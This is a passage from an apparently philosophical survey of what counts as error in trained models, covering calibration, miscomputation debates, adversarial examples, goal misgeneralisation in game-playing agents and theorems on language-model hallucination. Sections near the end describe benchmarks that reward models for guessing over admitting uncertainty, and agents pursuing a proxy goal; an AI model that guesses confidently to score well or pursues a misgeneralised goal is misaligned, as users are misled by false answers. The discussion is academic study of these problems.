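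Some researchers recalibrate classifiers to separate errors from miscalibration. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for confident wrong labels. The researchers first calibrated every classifier by temperature scaling, so that the overconfident errors they found would be systematic rather than artifacts of poor calibration. This aim makes sense only if a wrong label can be more than miscalibration.

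Later networks were not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that the best networks of its time were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several designs from the early 2020s were underconfident about ordinary photographs. One of these, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2 per cent of the pictures correctly, with a calibration error of 0.094. An older design labelled only 81.8 per cent correctly but had a smaller calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older design.

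Recalibration can also make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues tested the networks on pictures corrupted in 19 ways, such as by blurring, at five levels of severity. Corruption tends to raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, so the underconfident networks at first became better calibrated as the pictures got worse. Temperature scaling on clean pictures presumably removed this underconfidence. At the two most severe levels, it left one network, EVA, with calibration errors 0.018 and 0.034 higher than without it. The results for web photographs also didn't carry over reliably to medical images, where older-style convolutional networks were consistently the best calibrated.

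*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that in fields such as medicine and driving, ambiguous labels are a source of calibration error that earlier methods didn't address. Suppose ten doctors read ten scans, and for each scan seven see a tumour and three do not. A classifier that outputs "tumour" with a confidence of 0.7 for every scan matches the doctors' votes exactly. If the hospital records only the majority view, all ten outputs count as right and the same classifier looks badly underconfident. As with the stop-sign detector, whether the classifier is judged miscalibrated depends on what counts as a right answer.

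### Whether "miscalibrated" already finds fault

Someone who calls a trained model "only miscalibrated" may be trying to describe it without judging it, which is possible. Suppose an animal shelter learns that its classifier is right 70 per cent of the time when it outputs 0.9. The staff could leave the program alone and use a conversion table, as they might for a thermometer that always reads three degrees high. They would then treat 0.9 as a sign of something that happens 70 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two numbers would not be a failure by any person or by the program.

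Engineers who use temperature scaling hold the observed frequencies fixed and adjust the model's probabilities to match. They are treating the frequencies as a standard, so by "miscalibrated" they mean that the model falls short of it.

In a story van Fraassen tells, a man says "I promise to give you a horse" and doesn't deliver it. When accused of breaking a promise, he replies that he only made a false statement about himself, namely that he was promising. The reply is absurd because he was making a promise, not reporting on one. Van Fraassen thinks that a person who says rain is likely is similarly expressing an opinion, not merely describing her state of mind. If the classifier's 0.9 were just a readout of its internal state, it would be accurate whenever the hardware worked, whatever the frequencies, so we can call it miscalibrated only if we treat it as a forecast.

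If "miscalibrated" only means that a model's probabilities differ from observed frequencies, it is no more a criticism than noting that the model output "cat" when the animal was a dog. If it is a criticism, anyone who says that outputs can be miscalibrated but never errors has accepted that a standard applies to the model's probabilities, and needs to explain why none applies to its labels.

He might find one in the training. Guo and colleagues cite a standard result that the usual loss is lowest, on average, only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. Calibration could then be the purpose of training, while the rule "output the most probable label" is something the makers added. But calibration alone doesn't minimize this loss. In the rain example, forecasters A and B are both perfectly calibrated, yet A's average loss is 0.69 and B's is 0.33. If training sets the standard, a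 model should put as much probability as possible on the truth, and the 0.9 for "cat" falls well short of that.

A standard of this kind still doesn't specify who should act on it. Van Fraassen reports that weather forecasters who learn their Brier scores then improve them, but when a finished classifier has a bad score, an engineer has to choose a new T.

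## Errors in software and in trained models, since 2013

Since 2013 philosophers of computing have debated what counts as an error in a computer. They began with ordinary programs, and some have since asked what changes when a system learns its behaviour from data. An engineer who repairs an ordinary program usually has a specification of what the program should do, set independently of what it actually does. Engineers who adjust an image classifier have labelled photographs and a loss function, but nobody has written down what makes a photograph one of a cat.

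*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) uses a small program for factorials as an example. The program is specified to return the factorial of a whole number, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. A suitable algorithm returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number below it. For 3, it gives 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. A programmer then writes the algorithm in a language such as C. If she adds where she should multiply, the program prints 7 for 3, because 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. This output is wrong by the specification, and so is the output for every other number except 0, including numbers that nobody has tried.

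### Four kinds of error

*Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) argued that "malfunction", as philosophers normally use the word for artefacts, covers only one kind of computing error. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) summarises the four kinds that the 2013 paper distinguished. The table illustrates them with the factorial program.

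| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Someone misunderstands the task or another person's plan | The designer thinks the client wants a sum |
| Failure | The idea is right but someone carries it out badly | The algorithm has no instruction for 0 and never stops |
| Slip | Someone breaks the rules of the programming language | A bracket is missing |
| Operational malfunction | The hardware fails during a run | A memory chip burns out |

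Modern programming tools catch most slips before a program runs, but mistakes and failures can be very expensive. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) has imaginary pupils discuss famous cases. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on all but one of its servers. It then switched on a setting that started a new routine on the updated servers and obsolete code on the remaining one, and lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes. A pupil called Tau classes this as a failure. He classes the year 2000 bug as a mistake, because the people who stored years as two digits didn't expect their programs to last so long. A bank's program that read 2000 as 1900 could calculate interest for minus 99 years, which at 2 per cent would remove about $8,600 from a balance of $10,000.

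### Whether the machine itself miscomputes

In most of these cases a person has made a mistake. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, objected that we should not then say the machine has miscomputed. If its hardware works as built, it has carried out its instructions, and the error is the programmer's.

Dewhurst had earlier thought that a hardware fault could cause a miscomputation, but he withdraws this exception in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020). An AND gate is a component that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, whereas an OR gate needs only one high input. If an AND gate becomes too sensitive and starts to respond to a single high input, engineers will say that its output is wrong. Dewhurst replies that a gate follows a rule only in the sense that it responds to voltages according to its physical structure. That structure has changed,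 so the gate now computes OR, and does so correctly. He accepts that the gate is malfunctioning but denies that it is miscomputing. A machine whose power has failed isn't miscomputing either, since it has stopped computing.

Dewhurst doesn't want to ban the word "miscomputation" from casual use. He also allows that people who think all computation involves representation might count some misrepresentations as miscomputations.

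Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, would say that the gate does miscompute, because it computes OR when it should compute AND. In his account, a system's internal structure alone determines what it computes, but what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when the two differ. If two people intend the same device to compute different functions, it may miscompute by only one person's norm.

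On Tucker's account, solar systems may compute even if nobody uses them for anything. He thinks this is a small disadvantage, since his main opponent has to admit that a solar system would compute if a sufficiently clever alien used it to compute.

Dewhurst allows that this sort of difference explains what people usually call a miscomputation, so he and Tucker disagree mainly about the word. On both accounts, the gate's structure determines what it does, and the reason for calling the result wrong lies outside that structure. Likewise, when a classifier with fixed parameters labels a dog "cat", Dewhurst would say that it has computed correctly, and Tucker would say that it has miscomputed if something outside it sets "dog" as the right output.

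### Whether copies of a program can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Dewhurst's by comparing items of the same type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth malfunctions because it starts the car less often than other motors of its type. But a ballpoint pen of a type that barely writes works as well as anyone can expect of that type, so the fault is in the design. They think copies of a program are always like the pen. If a programmer meant to multiply x by y but typed x + y, every copy will add, and none will do it less reliably than the others unless the hardware fails.

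Some artefacts do their job but also cause damage, like an oven that cooks properly but scorches the floor because it has no heat shield. In 2008 an update for the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that Windows needs to start, and several thousand computers would not start afterwards. Floridi and colleagues attribute this flaw to the engineers' design because every copy of the update had it. They accept that a whole program can malfunction only in a loose sense, when it has a harmful side effect that a comparable program lacks or could lack.

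de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument makes two false assumptions. It treats a program as a self-contained unit, and it supposes that engineers use the program to control a machine's behaviour completely. But modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many other people take part in creating and running it. A program can therefore perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error. In their own summary, de Haas and Houkes add that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have foreseen it.

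Buda and colleagues agree that engineers lack complete control, but object that under this reply other engineers are still partly to blame. In the *EVE Online* case, for example, these would be the engineers at Windows who let the system accept a request to delete the file.

Copies of a trained classifier are as alike as copies of the game's update. If one labels a small dog "cat", they all do, so by Floridi and colleagues' argument none of them malfunctions and the fault lies in the design. But nobody chose the parameters one by one, and an engineer who read them all wouldn't find a place where someone wrote "cat" for "dog", so the assumption of complete control is even less plausible for a trained classifier than for ordinary software.

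### An odd translation

In January 2016 Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian word for Russia into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also turned the name of Russia's foreign minister into "sad little horse". The program had learned these expressions from Ukrainians who used them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. When Petricek's teacher brings up this case, Tau protests that it was not a real error, because the program followed the specification of its learning algorithms.

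Another pupil, Alpha, replies that this would be true only if the specification was for engineers to run a certain algorithm on text from Ukrainian websites. Omega thinks the specification must have been "do a good and accurate translation", which Tau calls a marketing slogan.

The teacher then asks what Google did about the problem. Beta reasons that if Google only removed the offending text, the data were a bad input and the program contained no mistake, but that if Google had to change the algorithm, the program did contain one. Epsilon finds it strange that the answer should depend on the repair. He seems to be right, since a team can often choose between several repairs and may pick the easiest. The choice may be evidence about the cause of the output, but anyone who knew both languages could see that the translation was wrong before Google changed anything.

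Epsilon also suggests that a specification has to grow as surprising cases turn up. He thinks it became apparent that "Mordor" was inaccurate only once the program had produced it. Perhaps nobody had thought of the case, but the requirement to "translate accurately" already covered it, much as addition covers sums that nobody has tried. It is fairer to call this requirement a slogan when translators disagree, for instance about whether to keep a joke or explain it.

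### A model without a specification

Buda and colleagues give a reason Petricek's pupils can't settle the matter. They divide a machine learning system into a training sample, a training engine and a learned model. The engine is ordinary software with its own specification. The learned model has no specification, because its function emerges only when the engine runs on the sample. They therefore think we should never judge the model apart from its training, and they sort its errors into three kinds.

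Design errors occur in the sample or the engine. Some are mistakes, in which choices are inconsistent. For example, an engineer might combine a loss that requires a probability with an output unit that can produce 0 or any positive number. Computing the loss can then require the logarithm of 0, which is undefined. Other design errors are failures, in which something is missing. If the engineer forgets to set how many examples the engine processes at a time, the software may use an unsuitable value. The data in the sample can also be inconsistent or incomplete.

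A prediction error is a mismatch between the model's label and the true one. Buda and colleagues regard some of these errors as inevitable. A model has to approximate the right answers from a limited number of examples, and its input may not determine the answer, as with the pets' birthdays. They also cite a theorem that all classification algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible datasets. This is weaker support, because those datasets include countless ones with no pattern to learn. A developer who wants to sort photographs of pets doesn't need an algorithm that works on all of them.

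They also claim that learned models inherently lack a specification, which seems too strong. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, and anyone can check all its possible answers against that exact specification, even though no one wrote the procedure that produces them. People often use learning because they can't state a rule for a task, such as recognising cats or translating well. In those cases, the model lacks a precise specification because of the difficulty of the task, not because it was learned.

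### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The third kind, an error of justification, can occur when the label is correct. Buda and colleagues take their example from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), in which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. Ribeiro's team wanted a bad classifier, so they chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. Buda and colleagues write as if many of the wolves just happened to have snow behind them.

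Ribeiro's team showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the students trusted it. The team then showed them that the classifier relied on the snow, using LIME, a technique that estimates which parts of a picture most affect the label. After that, only three students trusted it.

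The classifier produced its right and wrong labels in the same way. A critic who only checks the labels against the facts will find two errors and no fault in the other eight answers. To criticise those eight, she needs a standard for how a label is produced, such as that it should depend on the animal. A pupil who copies a correct answer from her neighbour also fails to meet a standard of this kind, though nothing she has written is false.

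One reason to hold a classifier to this standard is practical, since a classifier that relies on snow will fail when the snow melts. If that is the only reason, an error of justification is mainly a sign that errors of prediction will follow. But Buda and colleagues think there can be other reasons. Scientists want to know why a prediction is right, and would be dissatisfied with a classifier that relied on snow even if wolves never left it. In both cases, the people who use the labels set the standard. The experiment doesn't show that the classifier had reasons of its own, though the word "justification" might suggest it.

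### What users ask for

Buda and colleagues think that these three kinds still place too much responsibility on developers and treat the standard as fixed. In their second account, designers, users and others influence what counts as correct. They begin with two unforeseen uses of ordinary software in 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi started painting with the drawing tools in the spreadsheet program Excel, and its developers later improved and promoted those tools. Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which used macros, small programs that automate tasks, to spread by email and steal passwords. The software's makers responded by blocking macros from the internet. On this account, software miscomputes only when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids, and an unforeseen use may become part of the next specification.

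By this definition, "Mordor" was not a miscomputation unless someone had already forbidden it. For trained models, however, Buda and colleagues add two broader definitions:

- An implementation miscomputation occurs when some part of the system badly carries out the designer's intentions, judged by the facts or by an ideal of fairness.
- An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with the user's instructions or "informational states".

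Buda and colleagues tested an image generator from Microsoft. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, it produced realistic pictures of varied people. When they asked for "a person holding a knife", it produced cartoonish male characters, including a tomato, none holding a knife. Adding "in the kitchen" brought back the realistic pictures. They think that automatic measures to prevent violent or biased pictures caused the difference. If so, those measures may have done roughly what their designers wanted, while the user didn't get what she asked for. Buda and colleagues count the knife pictures as miscomputations of both kinds, but a refusal to draw something dangerous could conflict with only the user's instructions.

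The words about informational states are too broad if they cover false beliefs. Suppose a user believes that the moon is made of green cheese, and a language model outputs "The moon is made of rock." Conflicting with her belief hardly makes this output a miscomputation.

### What could replace a specification

If a learned model has no specification, people might use its training data instead. As with a specification, people usually choose the targets in the data before they see what the model does. But the data specify outputs only for the examples they contain. According to Buda and colleagues, two models can do equally well on a test and still give contradictory outputs for individual cases. If the data fit both models, we can't use them to determine which model is wrong about a new photograph. If the Ukrainian texts had been the specification for Google Translate, "Mordor" would have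 been a correct translation.

Engineers can use the same loss formula for any output, but they can't compute the loss for a new photograph, because it has no target. The loss also doesn't mark the point at which an output becomes wrong, since correct labels usually have some loss too.

The intended use does cover new cases. An animal shelter that wants each label to name the animal can apply this requirement to photographs not yet taken and use it to correct the training data. The intended use is probably the closest thing to a specification that most classifiers have, but it can be vague or differ from one person to another. The bank wanted to know who would repay a loan, while someone else might want to predict the assessors' scores.

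Petricek's Alpha proposes treating a program's tests as its specification. This works well for a factorial program, where a single wrong answer fails a test. But developers usually test a classifier by the percentage of labels it gets right. If they require 94 per cent, it can pass while mislabelling six photographs in every hundred. Anyone who wants to call those six labels errors has to appeal to the classifier's intended use.

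### Training on wrong labels

It can also be hard to say which task a model has learned. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give the wrong output. In one case, a network labelled an altered image of a panda as a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged the view, held by many researchers, that such examples were quirks of particular networks.

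"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment that started with ordinary training pictures and a classifier that already worked well. For each picture, the researchers chose a new label at random and altered the picture slightly until the classifier output that label. A picture of a dog might get the label "cat" but still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with their new labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures with ordinary labels.

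In a second version, they moved every label one place along a fixed list, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". A classifier that learned from what people can see in these pictures would call an ordinary dog a frog. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test pictures that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Training pictures | Small pictures, 10 classes | Larger pictures, 9 classes |
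|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with ordinary labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with labels moved one place | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would get only about 10 or 11 per cent right, so the new classifiers must have learned something from the alterations that also helps to identify real cats and frogs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the labels, and that classifiers use these patterns because training favours anything predictive.

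Preetum Nakkiran soon showed that this doesn't explain every case. He made altered pictures that fooled a classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so some adversarial examples seem to be just bugs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues reported that the hidden patterns were largely useless to networks trained by methods that don't rely on labels. The patterns' usefulness may therefore depend more on the training method than Ilyas and colleagues had suggested.

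In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner concluded from the early results that the patterns might be real features of the world that scientists could usefully study, or artefacts of how networks process pictures. A lens flare is an artefact of the camera, but someone who understands cameras can still learn from it where the sun was. Until researchers can tell which patterns are artefacts, they can't simply dismiss the network's response or trust it.

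If the original classifier labels an altered picture of a dog "cat", it has failed at the users' task, because there is no cat in the picture. The experiment doesn't change this, but it shows that the classifier may have detected a pattern that does occur with cats in ordinary photographs. We could call this success at a different task, though nobody had set that task. The training labels didn't distinguish recognising cats from recognising the pattern, because the two went together until someone altered the pictures.

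### The coin at the end of the level

The intended task was easier to state in an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward, and rewarded the agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right end of each of the 100,000 training levels. The researchers then moved it to random places.

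The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from failures in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Agents missed the coin less often when it was placed randomly in a small share of their training levels.

The game's reward rule applies to the new levels too, and by that rule an agent that runs past the coin has failed, so the problem here isn't a missing specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, makes this point with further examples. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert player. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player who visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was losing reward.

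It is less clear that the agent in the coin game succeeded at another task. "Reach the end of the level" describes its behaviour, but so might "keep going right" or "find the last wall". The levels on which it trained fit all of these as well as they fit "get the coin". (A theory on which training gives systems functions might favour the coin, because the coin brought the reward.)

Later research on a related agent suggests that there may not be a single alternative task. Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined such an agent's network and found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly steer the agent by changing these channels, and concluded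 that it pursued several goals, depending on the situation. An agent can therefore miss the cheese even though its network contains information about where the cheese is.

Dewhurst discusses a comparable problem in people, which Justin Garson calls a developmental mismatch. A child who becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home may stay aggressive after moving to a safe one. Garson argues that nothing in the child need have malfunctioned, because the behaviour suited the earlier home. Running to the end also suited the levels the agent trained on. This may explain why the agent missed the coin, but missing it was still a failure under the rules of the game.

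### Inevitable errors and who answers for them

Knowing how an error came about can make it seem that nobody is accountable for it. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum warned that programmers were excusing "bugs" as natural hazards of any large system. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, return to this warning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They think the excuse sounds more convincing for trained models, because misclassification is part of a statistical method and many experts would call it a feature. A model that gets everything right even arouses suspicion, since it has probably fitted its training data too closely and will do badly on new cases.

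Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection program that testing suggests will be right 94 per cent of the time. Its developers should then expect about 60 wrong results among 1,000 patients, and can call any one of them expected. If there are 90, chance is a poor explanation, because a true error rate of 6 per cent would produce 90 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such groups. Cooper and colleagues fear that developers may still blame a vague "bug" when the cause was negligence or a change in the kind of patients.

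Even if there are only 60 errors, some may have been avoidable. Suppose 40 of them involve patients with dark skin, and the developers used few photographs of dark skin in training. Better data might have prevented many of those errors, although no program would have been right about everyone. The figure of 94 per cent also doesn't show that the developers were right to use a classifier. Cooper and colleagues mention researchers who tried to identify criminals by their physical features. Such a classifier may do better than chance on its test data, but its makers assumed from the start that these features were a legitimate sign of criminality.

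An error that developers could once excuse as inevitable may count as negligence after better tools for finding bugs become available. The excuse that Rathkopf and Heinrichs offer engineers for strange errors also weakens once a type of error is well known. Developers in 2026 who trained a classifier on photos of wolves in snow, for example, would have little excuse if it relied on the snow to identify wolves.

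Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps to cause the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues allow that a society may hold people accountable if they can explain what happened or afford to pay for it, even if they aren't at fault.

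## False statements by language models and what calibration leaves out, since 2023

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a language model which predicts text well enough will state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if everything in its training data is true. "Hallucination" is the common name for a plausible but false statement by a language model. The proof links these falsehoods to good calibration, so it bears on whether miscalibration could be the only fault in a model's outputs.

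### Why a good prediction can be a false statement

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of text.

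Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well because people often write "tuna sandwich". But if a model makes up sentences like the one about Wilkins, nearly all of them will be false. The same probabilities serve both uses, but the person typing on the keyboard decides what to claim about her lunch.

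Suppose a model's training text never mentions Colin Merivale's birthday. If the model has learned only how people write about birthdays, it should give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 1/365. This is the best forecast available, and it is calibrated, since across many such people each date will be right about one time in 365. But if the model has to print one date, it will print a false one about 364 times out of 365.

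*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, traces hallucinations to fitting a model to the distribution of language, though a particular design can add other errors. Some people instead blame hallucinations on the way models produce one word at a time and can start a sentence that they have no true way of finishing. The paper rejects this as a general explanation because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for successive words, and people also speak one word at a time.

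### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to pieces of information, which they call factoids, rather than to single tokens. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated for single tokens, but mostly wrote gibberish. Suppose a model generates each factoid in some group once in a million outputs. It is calibrated for that group if those factoids also turn up, on average, once in a million ordinary documents. The model's probabilities therefore have to match how often people write something, rather than how often an event happens, as in weather forecasting. This is connected with truth only because Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents contain no falsehoods.

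The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the probability that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 0.2. Now suppose a model's training data consist of a million posts about people's lunches, each stating one fact, and half a million of these facts appear only once. About half of all future posts will state facts that aren't in the data. To be calibrated, the model must give about half of its probability to statements outside the data. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability will go to false statements.

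With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the following holds for n training documents:

Hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once ÷ n) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

If there are two million facts about lunches and a trillion possible falsehoods, the third term is 0.0006. With a million posts, the last term is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates at a rate of at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.0006 − 0.007, or about 0.49. A model that only repeated posts from its training data would never state a falsehood, but by the same inequality, its miscalibration must be at least 0.49.

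The result depends on several assumptions:

- The world doesn't change, and the training documents are independent samples with at most one factoid each, all of them true.
- The model writes without a prompt.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The last assumption fits facts like what someone ate for lunch, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new sums. Kalai and Vempala exclude these systematic facts and see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about them. The theorem also doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, since most real references appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all.

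Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Any model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data won't by itself prevent this. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes cases such as a model correctly outputting "14159 + 26535 = 40694" without having seen that sum.

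### From writing to judging

OpenAI's paper extends the argument to prompts, to the answer "I don't know" and to other kinds of error. It starts from the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Its authors take a set of plausible outputs and divide it into valid outputs and errors. They then imagine a test in which half of the items come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Anyone can use a language model to take this test by answering "valid" whenever the model gives an item a probability above 1 divided by the number of errors. The authors prove that

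error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid outputs ÷ errors) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration.

In Colin Merivale's case, one date is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so every date gets the answer "not valid". That answer is wrong for the valid date, which makes up half of the test, so the judging error rate is 1/2. Since δ is 0, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 0.997.

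The earlier result holds for birthdays in general. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

The inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A model that predicts from only the last two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", and will be wrong at least half the time if "she" and "he" are equally common. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. One likely reason is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. Lack of information might excuse a wrong birthday, but it doesn't excuse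 V3's answer, because the question contains everything needed to answer it.

### Calibration before and after further training

The δ in the inequality measures calibration at a single probability cut-off. It is the difference between the share of the training text that the model gives a probability above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output that gets one. If the shares are 0.7 and 0.6, δ is 0.1, and the model could lower its loss by making everything above the cut-off slightly more probable. Pretraining keeps making such adjustments, so δ should end up close to 0. A pretrained model is therefore likely to be calibrated in this weak sense, and if it is, the inequality implies that it will make errors.

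Developers next post-train the model to make its answers more useful and, often, to reduce hallucination. Both papers reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's confidence was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala regard this as the trade-off to expect from their theorem, with fewer hallucinations but worse calibration. But they add that calibration on multiple-choice answers is not the kind they study, so the measurements support the theorem only weakly.

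OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. By the paper's inequality it would have to be miscalibrated, but only as an imitation of human writing, in which people say "I don't know" far less often. By the weather forecaster's standard it could be perfectly calibrated, since everything it stated with certainty would be true. The theorems therefore show a conflict between stating only truths and reproducing the frequencies of human text, but don't imply that a model has to choose between stating truths and having well-calibrated confidence.

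This is a problem for the view that models can be miscalibrated but never in error. If calibration means calibration to text, the view implies that the database program is at fault and the model that guesses birthdays is not. If it means calibration to the facts, the view implies that neither is at fault, although the guesser produces 364 false statements for every true one and the database program produces no false ones.

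### A penalty for guessing

Post-training reduces hallucinations without eliminating them, and OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that tests are partly responsible. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will beat one that has the same information but admits when it is unsure. Of ten prominent benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. This argument from incentives assumes that developers train or select their models to do well on such benchmarks, which seems likely.

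"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. The paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its formula and would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds rather than three quarters.

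| Probability of being right | Average points without a penalty | Average points with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75 per cent. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

This rule scores the model's answer or its choice not to answer, so unlike the Brier score, it doesn't require a stated probability. If a model is right nine times in ten when it is 90 per cent confident, answering is its best policy under the 3-point penalty, but it still loses 3 points when it is wrong. The rule can thus penalise a calibrated model for a false answer even when answering was its best choice.

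Examiners choose the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that the penalty might ideally reflect the harm the answer is likely to do, but this depends on the task and the user, so the paper accepts that the stated confidence thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. It proposes putting the threshold in the instructions so that a model has the grading rules when it answers, as students did when older versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers.

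### Who divides valid outputs from errors

The proof in OpenAI's paper can't justify its division of outputs into valid ones and errors. The errors can be "an arbitrary subset of plausible strings", provided that the training text contains none of them and a few technical conditions hold. Suppose somebody trains a model on the writings of people who believe that the Earth is flat, and counts everything such people might write as valid and every other plausible sentence as an error. The inequality still holds, and "The Earth is round" counts towards the model's error rate.

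Das and Srivastava say that Kalai and Vempala's theorem has no "semantic" notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is anything the source of the training text has some probability of containing. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

The theorems assume a distinction between correct outputs and errors. People who apply them to birthdays already know what makes a stated birthday true or false, and can use the theorems to estimate how many outputs will be false. The assumption isn't a flaw in the mathematics, but it means the theorems can't be used to answer someone who denies that outputs can be errors. The distinction can also be unclear. In an example from OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The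 paper leaves out such cases because its definition of an error considers only the prompt and the response.

### Wrong answers with the right one in reach

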